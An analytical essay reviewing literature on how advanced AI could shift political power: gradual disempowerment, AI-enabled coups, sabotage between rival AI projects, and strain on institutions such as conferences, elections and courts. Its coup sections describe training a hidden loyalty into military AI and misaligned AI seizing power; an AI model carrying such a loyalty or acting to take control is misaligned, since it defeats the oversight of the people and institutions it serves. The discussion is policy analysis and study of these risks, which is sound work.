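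Democracies offer good evidence that a government with a large independent income does not always abandon its people. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that fairly strong democracies did not. Norway's oil fund now holds more than $300,000 for each citizen.

But Norway gets only about 30% of its revenue from oil. It still needs its people for most of the rest, and to serve as soldiers and officials. No country has ever been able to manage entirely without its people, so we can't learn from oil states what would happen if one could. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 75% of Saudi Arabia's. A democracy that came to depend on AI companies as heavily as Saudi Arabia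 depends on oil would be a much better test.

Retired people are another comparison. Most no longer work and few could fight, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper about making AI agents liable for harm, similarly replies to *Gradual Disempowerment* that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But retired people also benefit from the support of younger workers who expect to retire, and of officials who respect election results. If AI did those officials' jobs, elections would matter only as long as the AI, or whoever commanded it, accepted the outcome.

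Competition between countries could also make it difficult for governments to be generous to their citizens. In another of the essays, Drago and Laine argue that states have never been entirely free to choose how they treat their people. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could have bronze weapons, which they used to dominate everyone else. Iron was common enough to arm ordinary men, and power and wealth became more equal. A country that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone a basic income might similarly lose out to one that spent the money on more AI.

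This pressure is real, but it would have to be extreme to rule out all generosity. If the economy grew tenfold while the population stayed the same, a tenth of output would be enough to give everyone today's average income.

### Would people notice in time?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online essay, is the best-known criticism of Kulveit and his co-authors' paper and argues that people could deal with many of the problems as they emerged. A coup or a sudden takeover by AI might become obvious only when it was too late to resist, whereas a slow loss of influence would leave years to change course.

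The essay also questions whether handing decisions to an aligned AI would be bad, because human leaders are often selfish, closed-minded or incompetent, and refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* puts the slow kind of disempowerment at about ten times less likely than a catastrophe from misaligned AI or from an extreme concentration of power. This is one critic's guess, but it suggests that the paper's opponents can take the other political dangers very seriously.

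Defenders reply that people can notice a problem without solving it. Scientists have warned clearly about climate change for decades, and governments have still done too little. Defenders also doubt that "aligned" AI would be aligned with people in general. For example, a tobacco company with perfectly obedient AI would probably sell more cigarettes. Companies and government departments will own most AI systems, and these organisations already do things that few of their own members would choose.

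The disagreement is partly about timing. The critic is right that people could respond, for example by writing rules for how governments use AI, but they could do this only while they still had the influence.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios in which people lose power assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while that happens. Frontier AI depends on chip factories, power stations and enormous investment, and a country with mass unemployment and riots might stop building data centres, which would give people time to recover. However, a government with loyal AI might put down the riots and keep building.

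*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose all meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way to regain it. Relying on AI is not enough. People already rely on power grids that few of them understand, but they can still vote for a government that will run the grids differently.

### A coup without soldiers

Seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse, change sides or reveal the plan. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building and the coup collapsed within three days.

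Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection. Their argument has three premises:

1. Would-be dictators fail largely because they need soldiers, officials and other people to cooperate.
2. Very capable AI could do the work of most of those people.
3. A small group could gain control of enough of this AI.

It follows that a small group could take over a country, even a long-established democracy, against the wishes of almost everyone in it.

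The paper "AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into a model that the army later used. Or a few people could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy and weapons design.

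The third premise is the easiest to doubt, because several companies are developing frontier models and none is far ahead. If one company's executives plotted a coup, the government could use their rivals' models to detect and resist it. But a small lead could matter much more once AI does the research. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a scenario with 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up AI research only tenfold, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace. A leader that far ahead might find ways round any defence its rivals could build.

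Competition between companies would also do little to stop a president, because a government can buy AI from several companies and may be able to force them to cooperate. The law usually protects against a president, but courts depend on police officers, soldiers and officials to carry out their rulings. A legislature could replace some of that protection by requiring that military AI never follow the orders of one office alone. It would have to do so before any leader had AI that would obey them over the legislature.

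Developers could build other checks into the AI itself by training models to refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers should, and could let outside auditors search the models for hidden loyalties. Aguirre notes in Keep The Future Human that commercial models already refuse some requests, such as for help making a poison, even from employees of the company that made them. However, he suspects that companies keep more obedient versions for internal use, and safeguards do not help once somebody has a version without them.

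Preventing coups also conflicts with making AI obedient. A model that can refuse orders has to judge which ones are lawful, and it might judge wrongly. After a disputed election, for example, two candidates might each give it orders as the rightful president. It is probably safest for the model to refuse only clearly unlawful orders, such as an order to arrest the supreme court, and to wait for several institutions to agree when it is unclear whether an order is lawful. That would still protect people better than complete obedience to one person.

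One LessWrong reader argued that attempting a coup with AI makes it much easier for misaligned AI to seize power, because the plotters have to trust the AI and have few people to control it. A cautious plotter might therefore wait until alignment was reliable. Better alignment would then protect people from misaligned AI, but it would also make it easier for dictators to use AI that obeys them.

A coup also needs physical force. AI can already do much office work, but it would need large numbers of drones or robots to control a city. Until those exist, plotters would need human soldiers, who could refuse to take part.

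### The balance between state and society

A government can also become oppressive without a coup, by using powers that citizens already allow it. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, analyse this danger with an idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Freedom survives only in a "narrow corridor", where the state is strong enough to keep order and society is strong enough to restrain the state. Outside the corridor lies either a "despotic Leviathan", a state that crushes society, or an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to protect anyone. The argument is:

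1. Freedom depends on a rough balance between the power of the state and the power of society.
2. AGI could greatly increase the power of either side.
3. Institutions may not adjust fast enough to restore the balance.

Countries could then slide into despotism or disorder.

*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to score countries on the power of the state and of society. By these scores, Britain stays inside the corridor as both grow strong together, while China leaves it after 1949 and Iran after 1979. The Democratic Republic of the Congo scores about 3.2 for each, well below Colombia's 5.7 for the state and 6.4 for society. The model's training data probably included the theory, so scores that fit the theory are weak evidence that it is right. China and Iran also left the corridor after revolutions, so their cases are little help in judging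 whether a new technology could have the same effect.

Bullock and his co-authors offer some evidence that technology can shift the balance of power between governments and citizens. Factories brought workers together and made mass protest easier to organise and harder to suppress, which pushed governments towards democracy. During the Arab Spring, social media helped crowds mobilise against governments.

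AI could strengthen the state mainly by making people easier to watch. Police usually look through camera footage after someone reports a crime, but AI could analyse the footage from every camera as it is recorded. It could also enforce the law almost perfectly, which might be oppressive. Suppose the police catch one speeding driver in a thousand and fine her $200. Speeding then costs a driver 20 cents each time, on average. If AI caught everyone and the fine stayed the same, it would cost $200 each time.

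Bullock and colleagues give the example of Tesla, which programmed its self-driving software to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, as many human drivers do. This is illegal, but police officers usually ignore it. The habit was easy to see in a program, however, and Tesla recalled the software in 2022 after American regulators raised concerns. Bullock and colleagues hope that cases like this will lead legislators to fix laws that work only when people enforce them loosely.

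People could also use AI to hide from the state, by inventing false identities or moving money through arrangements too complicated for tax inspectors to follow. Even honest people might overwhelm a government if each had several AI agents filing forms, signing contracts and starting businesses. A state that could no longer collect taxes or enforce contracts would soon lose its authority.

These effects could partly cancel out, so the argument depends on one side gaining much faster than the other. That depends on who has the best AI. If a government or a few companies kept superintelligence to themselves, the main danger would be despotism. If anyone could download it, disorder would be more likely, and governments might respond with extreme surveillance to prevent attacks.

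The most uncertain claim is that institutions will adjust too slowly. Democracies did adapt to industrialisation, through social insurance and legal bargaining between unions and employers, but it took decades. Bullock and his co-authors think AI could speed up the next adjustment by helping officials consult millions of citizens, or analyse encrypted data without revealing anyone's private information. They cite Community Notes, a system on the social network X that adds corrections to misleading posts. It favours notes that people on both sides of politics find helpful, and its code is public. But correcting a post is much easier than agreeing on a budget, so this is only modest evidence that such methods could renew government institutions.

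Governments are often slow to use even good technology. Bullock and his co-authors describe a field study in which a program identified fake companies and inspectors confirmed that they did not exist, but the tax department was slow and inconsistent in acting on the results. This slowness delays both the growth of a surveillance state and the reforms that might prevent it.

### Amodei's hope for democracy

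Amodei hopes AI will improve democracies as well as preserve them. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he suggests it could make court decisions fairer and more consistent, help people get the public services they are entitled to, and bring uncensored information to people under dictatorships. He doesn't expect this to happen automatically, since AI can also produce propaganda and carry out surveillance.

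The Australian government's automated "Robodebt" scheme averaged people's yearly income over two-week periods and wrongly concluded that many had received too much welfare. It demanded repayment unless they could prove that they owed nothing. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) argues that the system shielded ministers from the harm they were causing, because poor people found it almost impossible to challenge the demands. It suggests that complaints would have overwhelmed human officials much sooner.

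*The Chancellor Trap* warns that AI could become such a good bureaucrat that governments lose their power to it while looking normal from outside. Ministers would still hold meetings and sign decisions, but AI would choose which facts reached them and write the first draft of every policy. Even a fully obedient AI could cause this if ministers never asked it for the facts they were missing.

Robodebt used simple arithmetic, so it is weak evidence about what intelligent systems would do. A good AI might have detected the averaging error, and claimants could have used one to write their appeals. Amodei's hope therefore depends heavily on whether citizens get capable AI of their own, and whether somebody has to answer their complaints. A royal commission exposed the scheme only after it had done years of damage.

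### Why rivals might attack

Governments would also have to worry about each other's AI. In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre argues that a race to build AGI can end in only four ways:

- The racers agree to stop, or an outside force stops them.
- One side wins and prevents the others from catching up.
- The racers destroy each other's ability to continue.
- Several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time.

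He considers an agreement very difficult because each side fears that the other would cheat. If one side seemed about to win, its rivals would have a strong reason to steal or destroy its work, which could start a catastrophic war. If several sides reached superintelligence at about the same time, they would have had little time to make it safe, so they would either lose control of it or confront each other with terrible weapons. He concludes that unless somebody stops the race, it will end in catastrophic conflict or with AI in charge.

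Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) includes a possibility that his list leaves out: the AI race might matter less than expected. Bottlenecks might slow AI progress, competitors might soon catch up, and existing governments might cope without much trouble. But countries could still go to war if they wrongly believed that the winner would rule the rest.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from the same fear and reach a more hopeful conclusion. Their argument is:

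1. A country that built superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival, either by dominating them or by losing control of it.
2. Its rivals would find out about the project in time.
3. They could disable the project before it succeeded.

Countries would therefore sabotage any attempt to get far ahead and, knowing this, none would try. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war.

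Domination is a serious fear because superintelligence might undo nuclear deterrence. A country that could locate every enemy submarine and mobile missile launcher, or shoot down any missile, would no longer have to fear retaliation. Its rivals might think they had to act before it gained either ability.

Rival states would have several options short of war. Spies could steal information about a project. Hackers could secretly corrupt its training data or, more openly, shut down a data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes would be among the most extreme options. Hendrycks and colleagues note that companies can't currently defend above-ground data centres against hypersonic missiles, and that building underground would take three to five times as long.

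The premise most likely to fail is that rivals would find out in time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that such a standoff is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. Satellite images can show a data centre, but not whether its chips are answering customers' questions or training a superintelligence. The decisive advance could also be a new method that runs on computers everyone already knows about.

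Countries can judge when to act more easily under nuclear deterrence, because they threaten to retaliate after an attack, which would be hard to miss. A country that sabotages a rival's AI project has to act first, on a guess about what the project will soon be able to do. Since there is no clear point at which AI becomes superintelligent, the country could attack a harmless project or wait too long to stop a dangerous one. If such mistakes had a 2% chance of starting a conflict each year, the chance of at least one conflict over ten years would be about 18%.

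To reduce this danger, Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that countries agree on which acts of sabotage are more serious than others, build data centres far from cities, and let inspectors check what the chips are being used for. AI inspectors might report whether a project broke the rules without revealing its other secrets. Hendrycks and his co-authors also accept that the standoff should not last for decades.

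AI could also weaken deterrence by making computer systems much harder to attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became resistant to hacking and secret sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. Countries would then have to choose between accepting a rival's superintelligence and bombing a nuclear-armed state.

Sabotage of nuclear programmes has had mixed results. The United States and Israel damaged Iran's nuclear equipment with a computer worm, and the Allies sabotaged Nazi Germany's nuclear programme. American cyberattacks did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. In each case the target had no nuclear weapons when the sabotage began or was far weaker than the country attacking it, so these cases are a poor guide to what China or the United States would do if the other attacked its data centres.

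Leaders have also been more restrained than the argument predicts. The United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, suggested attacking the Soviet Union before it could build its own, and in the early 1960s American officials considered disabling China's programme, but the United States did neither. These cases make a preventive war over AI look less likely than Aguirre suggests, although a rival's bomb did not threaten permanent defeat as superintelligence might.

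An AI race could do great harm even if nobody attacked. Before the first nuclear test, the physicist Arthur Compton decided he would accept at most a three in a million chance that it would ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that officials in an AI race would accept a risk of losing control above 10%, because falling behind would seem worse to them.

### A lead for the democracies

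Many people think the safest course is for democracies to win the AI race. Amodei argued in 2024 that a coalition of democracies should secure its supply of chips, keep the best chips from its rivals, and use its lead to gain a lasting military advantage. The coalition would then share the benefits of AI with countries that joined it. If this worked, he wrote, the world might reach an "eternal 1991", a permanent version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

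In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) give a more general reason to want one side far ahead. If many countries had AI that could invent cheap weapons able to destroy humanity, one of them would eventually use such a weapon or lose control of it. A single power with a decisive advantage could prevent this by controlling the technology or watching for anyone who tried to build it. They also warn that a race for that advantage would leave less time and money for safety.

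*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) criticises the word "eternal" because Amodei's essay describes democracy as fragile and then imagines that the right technology will make it permanent. Events after 1991 support this criticism. The United States had an enormous military lead, but Russia became authoritarian again and China never became democratic. Amodei could reply that a lead in superintelligence would be far larger and last longer.

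A larger lead would also frighten rivals more. Democracies could not be sure that a slight lead would protect them, but if they were about to become unbeatable, China would have the strongest possible reason to attack first. Hendrycks and his co-authors raise this objection to an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which would need a huge site that satellites could easily see. A promise to share the benefits might reassure some countries, but China's leaders would have to trust it just as they were losing the power to enforce it.

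A coalition that did win would still have to control its own leaders. Drago and Laine object that if a single dominant power became corrupt, nobody would be left to oppose it. Protection from foreign dictators would be worth much less if a president could use the same AI to ignore courts and elections at home. Anyone who wants the democracies to lead therefore also needs the domestic safeguards against a coup to be in place before the lead becomes decisive.

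## Would stopping short of superintelligence spare social institutions?

Safeguards against a coup work only if courts, legislatures and elections are functioning well at the time. AI that is not superintelligent already strains some institutions, mainly because it writes fluently, costs very little and is available to almost everyone. These systems would stay in use if companies stopped short of superintelligence, so how much stopping would spare institutions depends on how much of the expected disruption comes from them.

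### Twice as many papers

Many institutions have never had to limit how much people ask of them, because asking took effort. A research paper took months to write, and a lawsuit usually needed a lawyer. AI greatly reduces the work of preparing a paper or a lawsuit, but it reduces the work of reviewing one much less.

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science, where a committee of researchers decides which papers to accept. It received about 800 submissions in 2025 and again in 2026. For 2027, STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* predicted 1,200 to 1,600, or many more without new rules. Even with the new rules in place, STOC's public list shows 1,665 papers. That is about 17 for each of the 99 committee members, compared with about eight each if submissions had stayed at 800.

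Submissions to other conferences have grown too. SODA, which covers algorithms, had a 50% rise in a year. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, received 12,000 submissions for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027.

The committee expects many mediocre papers, but it also worries about authors who use AI to solve an important problem they don't understand, and so could not answer basic questions after their talks. In August 2026 the computer scientist Uriel Feige wrote in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that AI was producing more and more conference-quality papers almost entirely on its own. Reviewers can often reject a bad paper quickly, but a good one takes time to check, so better AI could increase their workload.

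After long debates, the committee voted to limit each author to five papers, name the authors and make all submissions public. Authors must also submit a 20- to 30-minute video explaining their work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI, with some disclosure. The video is probably the most useful rule, because it is easy to make only for someone who understands the paper, but watching all of them would take about 700 hours. The committee calls the rules experiments, and their effects will be clearer after it announces its decisions in February 2027.

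So far the conference has been strained, and it responded within a year. But its members understand the technology unusually well and could vote to change the rules. A court that received twice as many claims might have to wait for a legislature to change its procedures or pay for more judges.

### AI in the midterm elections

In the US midterm elections of November 2026, political groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026). Republican-affiliated groups produced about 90% of the advertisements. Some campaigns used AI only to replace stock footage, but one fabricated a monologue by a Texas Senate candidate.

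Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reports that by 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70% of them did not disclose the use of AI.

The factor of 3,000 is so large partly because campaigns had spent only about $60,000 on AI-generated advertisements in 2024. The research firm AdImpact had forecast $10.8 billion of political advertising for the 2026 elections, so the AI-generated share was probably below 2%. These figures also don't show whether the advertisements changed anyone's vote.

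Wrong answers about how to vote could do more direct harm, since a voter who gets the wrong deadline from a chatbot may miss the election. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put practical questions about voting to seven chatbots, and 14% of the answers from October were wrong or out of date. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports error rates of about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, but the nonprofit says it got similar results on the ordinary website. Microsoft says it has since improved Copilot's answers.

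Claude is one of the most capable chatbots but had the highest error rate of these three, so a lack of intelligence probably wasn't the main problem. Sending voters to the official election website would help more than making the model more intelligent. A ban on superintelligence would not have changed the advertisements or the wrong answers.

### How AI might destroy institutions

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Boston University law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey (2025) argue much more broadly that AI can ruin institutions without being very intelligent. They call current systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". By an institution they mean the shared norms of a field such as medicine or law, rather than the hospitals and courts that put those norms into practice. People maintain the norms by learning them from each other, arguing about them and gradually changing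 them. Hartzog and Silbey think AI interferes with this process even when it works as its designers intended.

Their first concern is expertise. When AI seems good enough, managers under financial pressure give it work that staff used to do. The staff then get less practice and no longer pass on what they know to their successors, so the institution loses expertise even when the AI is right. When the AI is wrong, somebody also has to find and correct its mistakes.

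Experiments give this some support. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues let some Turkish secondary school students use GPT-4 while practising mathematics. These students scored 48% higher in practice than students without it, but 17% lower in a later exam where neither group had AI. A second version of the chatbot, which gave hints instead of answers, largely avoided this harm.

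Experienced professionals may lose skills as well. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, covered four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors detect growths in the bowel. When the doctors worked without it, they found growths in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before the clinics introduced it. The study did not assign patients at random, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop. The result is still worrying because the AI was a narrow tool of the kind that many opponents of superintelligence want more of.

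The second concern is that AI "short-circuits" decisions. If an insurer uses AI to decide which medical bills to pay, patients may learn only that they owe more money. They can't see the rule the system applied, so neither they nor the staff can argue for changing it. AI also removes people who might refuse to follow a bad rule. Hartzog and Silbey give the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 declined to report an apparent American missile attack because he suspected a false alarm. Today's AI might also refuse some orders, but it risks nothing by doing so, and Hartzog and Silbey doubt that its objection would carry much weight.

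Their third concern is isolation. People who ask a chatbot instead of a colleague lose some of the contact that builds trust, and a chatbot that flatters them gives them little practice in handling disagreement. The evidence for this concern is weaker. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey of workers who had received "workslop", AI-generated work that creates more work for someone else. Of these workers, 42% came to see the sender as less trustworthy and 37% as less intelligent, though any careless work might have the same effect.

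### "Relative to what?"

Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects that Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with institutions as they ought to be. Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* reprints his summary, in which he asks what AI is destructive "relative to". For example, a chatbot may give worse advice than a good lawyer, but many people can't afford a lawyer and would otherwise get no advice. Perlman used Claude to draft much of his reply.

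This is a good objection to the claim that AI always makes institutions worse. It is less effective against the claim about expertise, because the Polish doctors did worse than they had before.

Another law professor, Paul Horwitz, largely admires the article but points out in his Jotwell review that public trust in institutions was falling long before chatbots. He cites the reporters at the *New York Times* who helped force out its opinion editor in 2020, although the newspaper kept news and opinion separate. In his view, AI is worsening a decline that had already begun. If he is right, removing AI would not by itself restore these institutions.

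The scientist Gary Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, praises the argument but thinks it applies only to current approaches to AI. Hartzog and Silbey say they mean current designs, but they also call the damage inevitable once AI is everywhere. The chatbot that gave Turkish students hints is evidence that a fairly simple design change can prevent some of that damage.

Hartzog and Silbey's claim that AI can only look backwards and rarely produces truly original ideas is also hard to maintain after the proofs of 2026. But those proofs strengthen their concern about expertise, because mathematicians have struggled to learn from them. The mathematician Terence Tao compared the method behind the Riemann proof to strip-mining. "You get all the fruits, but then the landscape is barren afterwards", he said, as quoted in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*.

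STOC gives some support to both sides. Hartzog and Silbey would predict its members' fear of authors who can't explain their own papers. But the members also noticed the problem, argued about it and changed their rules, which is the kind of adaptation that AI is supposed to destroy. The evidence therefore supports the weaker conclusion that AI damages skills and overloads procedures unless people redesign their work around it, not that it dooms institutions. Some institutions can make these changes much more easily than others.

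### A century of change in a decade

Redesigning an institution takes time, and more powerful AI might leave much less of it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining that all the discoveries and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 had happened in the ten years after 1925. People would have walked on the moon in 1929. The first test of an atomic bomb would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought even a 24-hour deadline would have led them to a much riskier decision.

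The danger is that technology would speed up while people still thought, slept and held elections at the old pace. If everything sped up equally, nothing important would change. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to living through a century at its normal pace while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. A president would face about 40 years' worth of new technology in one four-year term.

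Britain's industrial revolution shows how long adjustment can take even when technology changes at an ordinary pace. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. From 1840 to 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker, by 123% compared with 90%.

Political institutions were slow as well. Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771, but Parliament did not create a professional factory inspectorate until 1833. Manchester, by then one of the largest industrial towns in the world, had no member of Parliament of its own until 1832. If technology had moved ten times as fast and Parliament had acted no faster, more than six centuries of technical change at the original pace would have taken place during that 62-year delay.

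The comparison has limits. Some historians think wages grew faster than Allen estimates, and he attributes the delay in wage growth mainly to a shortage of capital, which better laws might not have fixed. Modern governments can also act quickly in an emergency. In 2020 Britain announced a scheme to pay the wages of workers idled by the pandemic, and employers could apply within a month. But that emergency was obvious to everyone, and ministers largely agreed on what to do. Writing good rules quickly is much harder when few people understand the technology, and even harder if a new technology arrives every few months.

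MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI advisers could help officials decide faster. They doubt this would be enough, since people would still need time to understand and debate the advice.

### What a ban on superintelligence would prevent

MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument from speed requires AI that can replace human researchers and run in enormous numbers, but not strictly superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. A ban that applied only to single systems far beyond human ability might still allow such AI. The table gives a rough judgement of what would cause each disruption and how much a ban on superintelligence alone would help.

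| Disruption | AI that could cause it | Effect of banning only superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Too many papers, lawsuits or applications | A general model that writes well | Almost none |
| Misleading advertisements and wrong answers about voting | The systems of 2026 | None |
| Professionals losing their skills | A narrow tool that is usually right | None |
| Officials approving decisions they can't check | Any AI that officials trust too much | Some, because the hardest decisions to check would come from the most capable AI |
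| Decades of technical change in a few years | AI that can replace most researchers | Large, but only if the ban also covered millions of such systems working together |
| Rulers who no longer need their citizens | AI and robots that can replace most workers and soldiers | Some delay, because superintelligence would probably speed up robotics |

Allowing only narrow AI would prevent more of this harm. It would largely stop the flood of AI-written papers, but it would not stop doctors from losing skills or prevent failures of simple automation like Robodebt.

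A ban would therefore help institutions mainly by giving courts, schools and election officials time to deal with today's AI before something stronger arrived. But they would have to use that time, and today's AI would continue to strain them in the meantime.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions will have time to adapt without a ban. Their essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), distinguishes the invention of new methods, such as large language models, from innovation, which turns them into products, and diffusion, which spreads those products through society. Invention can be very fast while diffusion takes decades, because firms have to reorganise and governments have to change laws.

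Early factory owners replaced their steam engines with electric motors and gained little. The large gains came after about 40 years, when factories had new layouts that put power wherever it was needed, and new ways of training and managing workers. Narayanan describes this history in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July keynote, and says the equivalent stage for AI has barely begun.

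AI spreads even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Such failures give hospitals and regulators good reasons to be cautious.

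Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. Even a brilliant AI system can move money or fire staff only if somebody gives it the means. They think people's abilities depend mostly on knowledge and tools, so AI can make people more powerful too. Narayanan says a company run by AI would be a disaster for human dignity and democracy, even if the AI were perfectly aligned. He wants laws and politics to prevent it.

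Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover, over prohibition. For example, after automated trading contributed to a sudden crash in American share prices in 2010, regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast, instead of banning trading programs. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies. They do not oppose all regulation, and a second Jotwell review notes that their argument leaves room for laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

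Some readers think "normal" is the wrong word for AI. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk tells Narayanan that a technology on the scale of electricity seems fairly abnormal even if it takes decades to spread. The post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* objects that Narayanan foresees chief executives leaving most big decisions to AI. Both are partly complaints about a label, but the second matters because the distinction between capability and power would offer little protection if executives routinely did what AI advised.

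### The theory against the events of 2026

The theory has fit the economic evidence well so far. AI has become far more capable, while total employment in the United States has barely changed. Narayanan's team also found that the accuracy of leading models rose dramatically over about two years, but their reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. That would explain why companies hesitate to use them without supervision.

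Its record on capability is worse. In his July keynote, Narayanan said that AI seemed nowhere near the leaps of insight behind great scientific discoveries. Four months later, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. In October, Tao had said he did not expect a proof before 2050. Yudkowsky called the result the agreed warning sign for dangerously advanced AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The article adds that this ability may not extend far beyond subjects like mathematics and programming.

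Narayanan could reply that a computer can check a proof, and that he had always expected AI to do best where checking is easy. His theory also concerns how fast AI changes society, which depends on more than its intelligence. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, agrees with him on this, though he is among the people most convinced that superintelligence is arriving. Wang wrote after the proof that in other fields "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. He thinks AI will soon automate its own improvement and that this will greatly speed up biology and weapons research too.

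A more serious gap is that slow diffusion protects an institution from its own hasty use of AI, but not from other people's. STOC's submissions doubled without the conference having to adopt AI, because individual authors could start using it at once. Litigants and political campaigns can too. Narayanan mentions in his keynote that AI has made lawsuits easier to file, which he counts as good news for lawyers' jobs, but it is less good for the courts.

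Kapoor and Narayanan similarly concede in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, that an attacker does not need to go through slow organisational change to cause harm. They do not expect the transition to be smooth by default, and say that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk from AI-assisted hacking.

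They still prefer resilience, because they think restrictions can delay the spread of dangerous abilities by only a few months. Their main example is cybersecurity. The first computer worms caused enormous damage, but governments did not restrict access to computers. Instead, companies paid people to report flaws, and released better software and faster updates. For years, anyone has been able to download free programs that find flaws far faster than people can, and defenders have made good use of them.

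But resilience also depends on competent government. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that it requires many agencies to cooperate and that the United States has done little so far. If institutions are too weak to enforce a limit on AI, they may also be too weak to prepare schools and hospitals for attacks. In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan says governments should protect the free press and the other foundations of democracy. Hartzog and Silbey would say that AI is already undermining those foundations.

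Narayanan now says the theory holds "unless and until" there is some break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. In August, Narayanan and Kapoor argued from two case studies that agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. But OpenAI's agents can already complete nearly half of its shorter research tasks, so such a break may come before long. If it does, the argument from speed becomes much stronger.

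### Using AI to strengthen institutions

AI can also help institutions with work they do badly now. The best-known experiment is *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), in which Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator with more than 5,700 people in Britain. Small groups considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The process had four steps:

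1. Each member wrote a private opinion.
2. The AI drafted many possible group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and showed the group the most promising.
3. Members criticised the leading statement.
4. The AI revised it, and the group chose the version they preferred.

In some groups a human participant also wrote statements, with a bonus for popular ones. Members preferred the AI's statements 56% of the time and rated them clearer and less biased. Groups tended to be less divided afterwards. The team found similar results in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

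A preference of 56% to 44% is modest, and the human mediators were amateurs. The participants also didn't have to live with the outcome, whereas a real assembly on taxes or immigration would attract lobbying. The software's main advantage may be scale. A skilled mediator can help only one group at a time, but software could help thousands, including groups that could never afford a mediator.

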